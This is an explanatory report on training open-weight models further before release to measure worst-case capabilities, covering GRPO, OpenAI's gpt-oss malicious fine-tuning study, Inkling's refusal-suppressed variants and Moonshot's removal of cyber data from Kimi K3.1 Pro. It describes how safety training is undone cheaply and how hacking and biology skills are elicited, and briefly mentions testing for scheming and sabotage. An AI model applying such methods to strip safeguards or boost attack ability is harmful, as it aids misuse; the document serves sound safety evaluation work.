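# Training Open-Weight Models into Agents as a Pre-Release Safety Test

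## Why testers train a model before its weights are released

In evaluator-run training, the developer of an AI model or an outside evaluator trains a copy of the model further before its release, then measures what the trained copy can do. Testers use this method on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the "weights") so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Because people can keep adjusting the weights after release, the model someone runs months later may have quite different capabilities from the one the developer tested.

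An ordinary safety test measures one set of weights. Users of a closed model get roughly what was tested, because the company runs the model on its own servers. This also lets the company filter requests, block accounts or go back to an older version. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an older version of GPT-4o after outside testing showed that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model for download, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have.

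The developer also does not decide how much further training takes place. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines defences against harmful fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller body of data). It identifies the central difficulty as the outsider's ability to choose the training budget after release, when the defence is already fixed. For two such defences, repeating the attack with other random seeds or learning rates overturned the conclusions of the original evaluations. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when evaluated by people other than their inventors.

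Open-weight models are also only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Developers of leading closed models have rated some of them "High" risk for cyber and biological misuse, and have added safeguards that do not work once a model's weights are public.

### Three levels of elicitation

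Most of the worry concerns agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools and reacting to what they return. The weights only turn text into more text, so an agent also needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) uses a scaffold for repairing Python programs. The model reads a bug report and then writes one command at a time. It can search the files, run shell commands and replace a range of lines. When it submits its repair, a program runs the project's tests. The task, the sandboxed computer with its tools, and the scoring program together form the environment. One complete attempt, from bug report to submission, is called a rollout.

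Elicitation is any effort to bring out the most a model can do, and some methods change the model more than others. Prompting and scaffolding leave the weights unchanged, and the tester instead writes better instructions, supplies better tools or allows several attempts. Refusal removal changes the weights so that the model complies with requests it would have declined, but it does not aim to add skill. Removing refusals is cheap, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several demonstrations, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

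In skill training, the deepest level, the tester trains the model to do better at the work itself. For multi-step tasks with tools, the tester uses agentic reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the tasks and the training program updates it towards the attempts that scored well. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the name malicious fine-tuning (MFT) to refusal removal and skill training in a dangerous domain.

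Software repair shows why a tester might stop too early. Suppose a tester asks a chat model about a library that misreads dates written in the European order. The model explains the fault correctly and names the function responsible. The tester then puts the model in a scaffold whose edit command requires exact line numbers and indentation. The model gets the format wrong, receives an error message, writes nearly the same command again and runs out of steps. Clearer instructions help somewhat. Removing refusals doesn't help, since the model never declined to fix the bug. The tester would report that the model can talk about code but cannot act as an agent, which would be accurate for the weights as tested.

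Golubev and colleagues started from almost this position. They used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose main weakness in the scaffold was badly formatted commands. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 repair tasks and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, about 9 per cent of the total. They trained the model on those attempts, then put it through two stages of reinforcement learning. The scores below come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts.

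| Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After training on its own successful rollouts | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After the first reinforcement learning stage | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After the second reinforcement learning stage | 39.0% | 58.4% |

The model also improved on tasks that the researchers kept out of training and used only for testing. Its single-attempt score rose from 14.5 to 35.0 per cent on one month's batch of new repair tasks, and from 14.6 to 31.7 per cent on the next month's.

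Testers could also look for hidden ability by giving the original model more attempts at each task. In the table, however, the original model solved only 31 per cent of the tasks in ten attempts, fewer than the trained model solved in one. It is unclear whether a hundred attempts would have closed the gap. The trained model learned from its own occasional successes, without demonstrations from a stronger model, and an outsider who downloads the weights can train it the same way.

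The size of the jump depends on how the developer has already trained the model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct used the tools poorly at first, so it had a lot of room to improve. Wallace and colleagues expected further training to bring only targeted improvements to gpt-oss, because OpenAI had already trained it extensively with reinforcement learning. A tester who knows little about a model's earlier training has to train it further to find out how much it can still improve.

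### One reinforcement learning update

The most common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on math problems. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models. GRPO also works on the date bug.

The training program starts by opening eight identical sandboxes and running the model once in each. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. One goes straight to the faulty function, while another uses its steps to read documentation. The scoring program then runs the tests and gives each rollout a reward r, here 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In this example, two of the eight rollouts succeed.

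Next the program compares each reward with those of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

A_i is the advantage of rollout i. The mean of two ones and six zeros is 0.25. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the usual formula for the standard deviation, which takes the square root of the average squared distance from the mean over the whole group. Here the average is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each successful rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failed one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58, with the eight values adding up to zero before rounding.

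When rewards are either 0 or 1, the advantage of a success simplifies to √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of rollouts in the group that succeeded. If one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, but if seven succeed, each gets 0.38. Training therefore reinforces a success more strongly the rarer it is. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

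The Qwen experiment included preliminary training because a group of attempts that all fail teaches the model nothing. Before any training, the model failed all ten attempts on 69 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Had those been training tasks, it would have learned nothing from more than two thirds of the groups. Preliminary training on the model's own successes reduced the share of tasks it always failed to 57 per cent. The same problem can mislead a safety tester. If the tasks are too far beyond the starting model's ability, the run produces no improvement, and the tester may mistake the flat curve for evidence that the model cannot learn the skill.

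Finally, the program updates the weights. For each token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote in a rollout, it calculates the small change to the weights that would make that token more likely at that point, then multiplies the change by the rollout's advantage. This makes tokens from the two successful repairs more likely and tokens from the six failures less likely. A limit called clipping keeps a single group from moving the weights too far. If the limit is 0.2, a token in a successful rollout stops contributing to the update once it is 20 per cent more likely than when the model wrote it. Some implementations also add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, but many leave it out.

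Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a pointless file search before a correct repair is reinforced as much as the repair itself. Training needs many rollouts to favor useful steps over useless ones, which also appear in failures. The program then discards the rollouts, draws new ones from the updated weights and repeats the cycle. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, which testers can run on the held-out tasks to measure the model's progress.

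Golubev and colleagues used a variant of GRPO with ten rollouts per task. They dropped rollouts with zero advantage and applied a small penalty to those that took too many steps. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model, typically of about the same size, to estimate how well each attempt is going. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and helps an outsider with a downloaded copy as much as it helps the evaluator.

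### Who runs the test

The developer is the obvious candidate to run this test because it has the weights, the training software and the machines, and it decides whether to release the model. When OpenAI faced that decision for gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues used the same training software that the company uses for its own reasoning models, which no outsider could easily match. But a developer also has something to lose if the trained model turns out to be dangerous, and the results of a half-hearted training run look much like those of a thorough run that found no danger. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests of modified weights, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

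A contracted evaluator sells a judgement that people outside the company can rely on. The uses of independent testing listed in the Singapore Consensus include checking developers' claims, supporting purchasing decisions and raising public trust. The evaluator does not control how much access or time it gets, so it needs a contract that provides enough of both to train the model properly.

A government institute doesn't sell models or depend on clients, so it is interested in releases from all developers. It wants to know what any capable group could do with the next model, ideally early enough to advise against releasing it, and it wants methods for comparing models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also researches safeguards for open-weight models and has written a checklist of questions that developers could answer about such a release.

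### How the practice developed

The idea that a finished model can still improve a lot is older than the tests based on it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques applied after a model's main training, from step-by-step prompting to fine-tuning for tool use. They compared the techniques by "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. For most techniques the gain was more than fivefold, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools for about 0.1 per cent of its training cost, and then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics.

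These estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers, and a gain in arithmetic is weak evidence of a gain in anything else. But their proposal of a "safety buffer" has held up well. Developers would introduce protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one they consider dangerous, to leave room for what others may add later. The size of the buffer depends on a guess about future gains, and evaluators can replace part of that guess with a measurement by training the model themselves.

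In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act if capabilities grew. At the time, developers mostly reported how often a new open-weight model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that such evaluations "study the *released* version of the model". OpenAI published their account of training gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity before its release in August 2025. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

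Official and academic advice has since moved towards the practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names two techniques as among the most important: filtering harmful material out of the training data, which lowers the risk, and full-access audits, which measure it. An auditor who can only prompt the model cannot find out what happens when someone changes its weights, so the institute's researchers call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step for open-weight releases". They present their ratings as best guesses. The Singapore Consensus also treats malicious fine-tuning as a requirement for worst-case assessment, and adds that it remains uncommon and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

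The most recent recommendation is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops and releases the open-weight GLM models. They say that developers should assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning, and that auditors need access to the weights and internal states. They also say that simulated attacks of this kind give "tighter upper bounds" on the danger than ordinary tests. Strictly, the result is still a lower bound, because a training run shows what one team achieved with one budget and a better team may get further, but it is more informative than the result of an ordinary test.

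Tse and colleagues concede two fair objections to making this a routine requirement. The first is that few outsiders can afford to fine-tune the largest models. They answer that one capable group is enough, because it can publish its modified version for everyone else to download. The second is that a model that scores high after training may add little danger if equally capable models are already freely available, so they ask for comparisons with existing models. Wallace and colleagues made such comparisons for gpt-oss but cautioned against relying on them alone, since a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

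Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing dual-use risks. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. The company then offered wider access through an online service, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

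## Tests run before the release of gpt-oss, Inkling and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before publishing an open-weight model, OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Moonshot AI each compared it with an altered version of the same model. In 2025 OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In 2026 Thinking Machines removed the refusals from its Inkling models, and Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without hacking-related data, then released the version without it. Only OpenAI set out to make its model more skilled and measure the result, so its study is the best evidence of the three on what such training achieves.

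### How OpenAI set up the gpt-oss test

OpenAI judges its models against its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" in any of these areas would significantly increase the risk of severe harm by existing means. In biology, for example, it would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues tested how close an outsider could bring gpt-oss to that level in biology and cybersecurity.

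The gpt-oss tests used a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, so the scores differ slightly from those for the final version in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document for the release. The testers assumed an attacker with technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget who could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's in-house training software to simulate that attacker, and they set gpt-oss to its highest reasoning effort throughout.

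The team first trained the model not to refuse, using a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team reported results for both this version and the fully trained one, which shows roughly how much of each gain came from skill training and how much from compliance.

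### Biology training with a web browser

For biology, the team trained the model to alternate between reasoning, searching the web and reading the results. The original gpt-oss could already use a browser, but OpenAI had previously found that browsing raised biology scores substantially, so the team wanted the model to browse better. The training data combined public and in-house biology questions with the browsing tasks that OpenAI had used for Deep Research, its web research product. The team also built exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at this task in early experiments.

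Scores rose on many of the biology tests during training. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scores about zero because it refuses to answer, while the trained model exceeded the expert baseline of about 20 per cent. But Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and to the browser. On troubleshooting laboratory protocols, where the team had added data specifically to help, the trained model still fell short of the experts. Running several copies of the model on each question and taking the most common answer didn't help either.

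The team compared the trained gpt-oss mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other in-house biology tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the trained model scored about the same as o3 on these, and three to five points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 when R1-0528 could also browse.

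OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss knew about biology by filtering hazardous material from the original training data and cutting several biology-related datasets by about half. To check the effect, the team removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Relative to their general ability, the two models did about equally well on biology, so the cut had added little safety. The result also suggested that putting more biology text back in would not quickly help an attacker much, although Wallace and colleagues still list restoring the filtered documents as one way someone might beat their result.

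### Cybersecurity training with a terminal

Most of the cyber training and testing used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the organisers of a hacking competition hide a short string of text in a deliberately flawed program or file for contestants to find. Scoring is easy because a program only has to check whether the contestant has the right string.

The team sorted public challenges by difficulty and trained the model on 264 of them, from the high school, collegiate and uncategorised sets. The team kept the professional set for the final test and used a separate public benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. In each rollout the model worked in a sandboxed terminal with security software installed, and it could browse the web. Because people publish solutions to old challenges, the team had o3 search for sites with solutions and then blocked them, along with pages that contained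 the answer. The team saw no cheating through the browser.

The model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but the gain was within the original's error bars. It still scored below o3 on every cyber test.

The team also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a chain of steps to reach a goal. It rated four of them easy and one medium, and expected a security professional to be able to complete them all. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0 per cent. This is good evidence that none of them could carry out even a fairly simple operation alone. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of training, because a model could improve a great deal at the early steps and still score zero for failing to finish.

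Refusal removal and browsing had produced most of the biology gains, but they helped little on the cyber tasks. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse 74 per cent of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 per cent of the time.

The team then tried other ways to raise the score, but none added more than four percentage points. It trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a predecessor of o3, both as written and after gpt-oss had reworded them. It also had gpt-oss propose several commands at each step and pick the best one.

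That left simple repetition. An attacker can try a challenge many times, so Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75 per cent of the professional set at least once. They fitted this curve to their scores:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, k is the number of attempts and α reflects how correlated the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower α means the model tends to fail the same challenges again, so each retry adds less to the chance of success.

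A hypothetical model that solves 20 per cent of challenges in one attempt would exceed 75 per cent by the seventh if the attempts were independent. If α were 0.31, it would need about 360 attempts to do so. For gpt-oss, the fitted curve gave 367 attempts.

The team calls this a naive estimate, and a small error in α would change it a lot. In the illustration, raising α from 0.31 to 0.4 cuts the number of attempts from about 360 to about 100. What the estimate means in practice also depends on the target. Someone searching a copy of open-source software for flaws can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing, but repeated attempts on a live system are likely to set off alarms.

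### Agentic failures and the missing self-improvement test

Wallace and colleagues found that most of the failed cyber attempts had little to do with security knowledge. The model misunderstood the time limits on its tools and wasted time on slow commands. It also made formatting mistakes when calling tools, overlooked hints, abandoned promising approaches and sometimes guessed an answer instead of continuing. The team describes these as failures of general agentic capability. It was not surprised that more cyber training changed little, since OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent.

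That explanation is plausible, but the same failures would appear if the training tasks gave the model too little practice at the skills it lacked. Suppose an agent has to repair a large program whose full test suite takes 40 minutes, while its terminal stops any command after ten minutes. A competent agent runs the few relevant tests first and leaves the full suite running in the background. A model could train on hundreds of small bugs with ten-second test suites and never need to learn this. Its score on the large program would not improve, and the tester might conclude that the model had reached its limit.

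The gpt-oss experiment does not show which of these explanations is right, because the team trained the model on individual challenges and then tested it on the longer ranges. The team could have trained another copy on long, harmless computer tasks and tested it on the same ranges. A clear improvement would have shown that the model had lacked general practice with long tasks. The team did not report such a run.

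OpenAI also did no further training for self-improvement, the third category in the Preparedness Framework and the one closest to autonomous technical work. To reach High in this category, a model must be as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Wallace and colleagues left it out because they considered gpt-oss far from that level and thought a modest amount of extra training was unlikely to add much, since the model's original training already included many software engineering and research tasks. OpenAI tested the released model and the version with refusals removed on work such as freelance programming jobs and replicating research papers. It found the results impressive for the model's size, but not near High.

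OpenAI measured self-improvement only at the two shallower levels of elicitation. It expected training to add little, which may well be right and is consistent with the small gain in cybersecurity, but evaluator-run training is supposed to check such expectations. The study also used simple scaffolds, with one agent and basic tools. Among its limitations, it lists earlier findings that agents do better at cyber tasks when the scaffold tracks progress and delegates work to other agents.

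The study shows that a skilled team with 264 short challenges could not turn gpt-oss into a capable independent hacker. It leaves open how far gpt-oss would get after training on tasks that last for hours, or with a scaffold designed for such tasks.

### Comparing a trained model with untrained rivals

OpenAI based its decision partly on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already download. For biology, it compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. At first it had mainly the DeepSeek model to compare with. The other two came out partway through the tests, and OpenAI concluded that, with these two available, gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level of biological capability among open-weight models.

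The trained gpt-oss was the strongest of the open-weight models on most of the in-house biology tests, usually by a small margin. But OpenAI did not train the other models further, and on the long-form threat questions it ran them without a browser and relied on prompts designed to get around their refusals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what the other models could do in the worst case. To partly correct for this, they also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built by adding browsing to DeepSeek R1.

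The mismatch in training seems to make OpenAI's conclusion safer. Suppose trained gpt-oss scores 60 on some test and an untrained rival scores 57. Training the rival would probably raise its score, so the true gap should be smaller than three points. Wallace and colleagues reason similarly, saying that most differences in the set-up probably favoured their own model.

The argument depends on 60 being close to the best score anyone could get from gpt-oss. If a better team could raise gpt-oss to 75 and the rival only to 65, the release would add ten points, and the original comparison would not show this. Wallace and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the released gpt-oss and its rivals without a browser. On most tests, at least one other open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. But this compares the models as released, and attackers may find one model easier to improve than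 another. Wallace and colleagues say they did not measure ease of fine-tuning. They would have had to put every model through the same training, and they did not have the capacity for that.

For cybersecurity, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3 and not with any open-weight models, so the case for release there rests on gpt-oss doing poorly in absolute terms.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It sent them an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and held a one-hour question session. According to OpenAI, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High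 level in biology or cybersecurity, even after the extra training.

METR (2025) published its own account on 23 October, eleven weeks after the release. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit the account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked it to remove a passage comparing the published study with the earlier draft, which the company considers confidential. METR complied and says its conclusions did not change.

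OpenAI let reviewers suggest additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous capabilities, but only if the company could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That was long enough to correct a test or add some training data, but building a new collection of long, realistic agent tasks would probably have taken longer. OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights.

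METR also had to advise on the method before seeing it applied to gpt-oss. The early results it received were for o4-mini, which OpenAI had put through malicious fine-tuning first, and included transcripts of that model's test attempts. This order left OpenAI time to change its plans for gpt-oss, which it did. METR later checked the changes by reading the published study.

Some of METR's advice concerned ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The closed model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so METR thought a model's score on it might determine whether OpenAI rated the model High. METR recommended training data closer to that test, and OpenAI added the exercises with deliberately inserted errors. An earlier version of the test had also overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again.

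METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR's table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on further tests, one of three requests for information, and none on safeguards, where METR had made one. METR reports both figures without reconciling them. Six of the recommendations were urgent, and METR considered five of those implemented and one partly addressed.

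That remaining item was a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that it makes a "holistic" judgement from test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had recorded them.

This weakens the published result more than the disputed count does. Readers can see that trained gpt-oss generally scored below o3, which OpenAI rated below High, but not how far below High either model was or which additional points would have changed the rating. METR suggested that developers publish fixed thresholds, or at least show updated ones to outside reviewers before running the tests.

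METR also raised a case outside OpenAI's assumptions: a biology start-up with a larger budget could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights. OpenAI did not ask the reviewers to consider this, although letting people build on each other's versions is one of the main reasons to publish weights.

### Removing refusals from Inkling

Thinking Machines had particular reason to expect that people would train Inkling further, because it runs Tinker, an online fine-tuning service, and released the model on 15 July 2026 with customisation as an intended use. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token.

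Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes "a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities". The company trained variants of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. It found that the variants provided no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) uses the name "refusal-suppressed variants", which is more exact because the company describes no training intended to make either model better at the tasks.

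Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous capabilities in weapons-related and cyber tasks, while Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and conversations with vulnerable users. They reported no capability that would meaningfully add to the risk already posed by existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines published its conclusions without scores for the dangerous-capability tests, so outsiders cannot tell how close Inkling came to showing such a capability.

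The gpt-oss study gives some support for stopping at refusal removal. In biology, refusal removal and browsing accounted for most of the gain, and further training achieved little in cybersecurity. Inkling also had less to gain from learning basic tool use than the Qwen model in the software repair experiment. It already solved 77.6 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whereas Qwen started at 11.4 per cent.

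On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line, Inkling scored 63.8 per cent, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, scored 82.7 per cent. The gap suggests that a model of this general kind can become a considerably better agent, so a test without skill training may miss abilities that such training would add. But anyone who wanted a better agent could already download GLM-5.2, which supports Thinking Machines' view that Inkling added little risk. Testing Inkling with its refusals removed may have been enough for this release, but the same test would be much weaker evidence for a model more capable than other open-weight models. Thinking Machines says that it will have to change its approach as its models near the frontier.

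The company also tested Inkling for loss of control, covering its agentic ability and its potential for deception and sabotage, and found it "materially below frontier capabilities". Inkling's model card mentions refusal-suppressed variants only for the weapons-related and cyber tests. The published evidence on its autonomy, like that on self-improvement in gpt-oss, does not include the effect of further agentic training.

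### Removing cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot did the opposite and tried to keep a dangerous skill out of its model. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 23 October 2026 and published the weights in November. In the launch post on its Kimi blog, the company says it used much more computing power for this later training and ran reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks.

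The model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its training grew. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises Moonshot's explanation that some security material had been mixed into the general training data and that some reinforcement learning tasks concerned security. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a Reuters story, the company did not want its published weights to push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" any further.

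Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The agent received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to produce a working attack with the usual protections switched on. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
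|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cyber data (released) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the cyber data | 90.5% |

Few developers publish a comparison like this. The score rose by 57.2 points from Kimi K3 with the cyber data and by 47.7 points without it, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase by removing the data. The rest came from training that it kept. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so it presumably retained any security knowledge already in K3.

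Thinking Machines has suggested that developers could separate some dangerous abilities from general intelligence, particularly in biology, where a model depends on facts from specific documents. The Kimi result suggests that this will be harder for hacking. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one, such as reading unfamiliar code and testing a guess, and removing those skills would make the model a worse programming assistant.

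The scores also bear on OpenAI's expectation that gpt-oss, already heavily trained, would make only targeted gains. Kimi K3 was also a strong agent, yet its successor more than doubled Kimi K3's exploit score after further training on a broad mix of tasks that excluded the material Moonshot had identified as cyber-related. Moonshot has not published how much compute the training used, and it may be far more than OpenAI assumed an attacker could use. Kimi K3 is also much larger than gpt-oss-120b. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that a heavily trained model has little left to learn. It also supports the idea that general agentic practice can raise cyber ability more than a few hundred cyber exercises can.

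Unlike OpenAI's test, Moonshot's comparison measures how much skill the company kept out of the model by removing data. It does not measure how quickly an outsider could restore that skill by training the released weights on security tasks, and Maier's summary of the company's cyber section mentions no test of that kind. The version with the cyber data reached 90.5 per cent, which gives a rough idea of what an outsider might recover. A determined outsider might exceed that score by training the model specifically to write attacks, which Moonshot had not done.

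Moonshot could have run a direct test fairly easily, because it already had the removed security tasks, the training software and both versions of the model. It could have trained the released version on those tasks and recorded how many steps the score took to rise from about 81 per cent to 90.5 per cent. If a small run had been enough, the removal would have delayed a capable attacker by very little. If the score had stayed near 81 per cent, Moonshot would have had much better evidence that its method works.

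The company instead defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months, and that open weights help organisations check their own software. Maier notes that outsiders cannot verify a ranking based on an in-house test.

Government tests offer a partial check. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in this area a month earlier, reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The network had no active defenders, so completing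 the attack shows that a model can attack small and poorly protected systems.

AISI tested the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three new and better-protected ranges. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 8 December 2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range, but no open-weight model had performed this well before.

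This fits Moonshot's claim that it did not extend the absolute frontier, since stronger closed models existed by then, but the release did extend what people could do with downloadable weights. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, and found in December that this gap had broadly held. A developer that promises only to stay behind the closed frontier can therefore release a more dangerous model every few months without breaking its promise.

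### What each developer trained for, measured and published

Inkling and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Casper and colleagues had looked for tests like OpenAI's. Neither developer has described training its model in dangerous skills and measuring how capable it became.

| Release | Training used for the comparison | What the developer measured | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Refusal removal, then reinforcement learning for biology with a browser and for cybersecurity with a terminal. No further training for self-improvement. | Biology tests, professional hacking challenges and five cyber ranges, compared with o3 and, for biology, with untrained open-weight models | An outline of the method, scores, failure analysis and limitations. It kept the trained weights and the thresholds for High private. |
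| Inkling (July 2026) and Inkling-Small | Refusal removal | Weapons-related and cyber ability, compared with other open-weight models | Conclusions, without scores for the dangerous-capability tests |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Two versions, one with cyber data and one without | Success at exploiting recently disclosed software flaws, on an in-house test | Scores for both versions and for Kimi K3, with no reported attempt to train the skill back in |

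## Choosing which outsider to imitate and what compute that takes

A tester has to stop training at some point, and a richer or more patient outsider could always train longer. The tester therefore needs to write down, before starting, which outsider the test imitates. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a low score comes from the model's limits or from a small training budget.

### Describing the outsider

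The outsider must be able to run reinforcement learning on a large model without damaging it, and must know a subject well enough to write useful tasks. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with both skills. They note that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has.

People and GPUs, the processors that do the training, are easier to put a price on than data, because outsiders may have data that the tester lacks. The gpt-oss team had plenty of cryptography puzzles to train on but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A company with ten years of private bug reports and fixes could train a repair agent on tasks that no evaluator has seen.

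An evaluator usually has a few weeks before the release date, but outsiders have as long as people keep using the model. In that time, GPUs get faster and researchers publish better training methods.

The description should also specify which stronger models the outsider can learn from. OpenAI used o3 to plant the errors in its laboratory protocols, which an outsider with paid access could have done too. For the cyber demonstrations, it used an unreleased predecessor of o3 that outsiders could not get. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, allowed no outside help because it makes it harder to tell how much of the risk comes from the model itself. That rule is good for attributing risk but too strict for predicting what happens after a release, since real outsiders will use any model they can rent.

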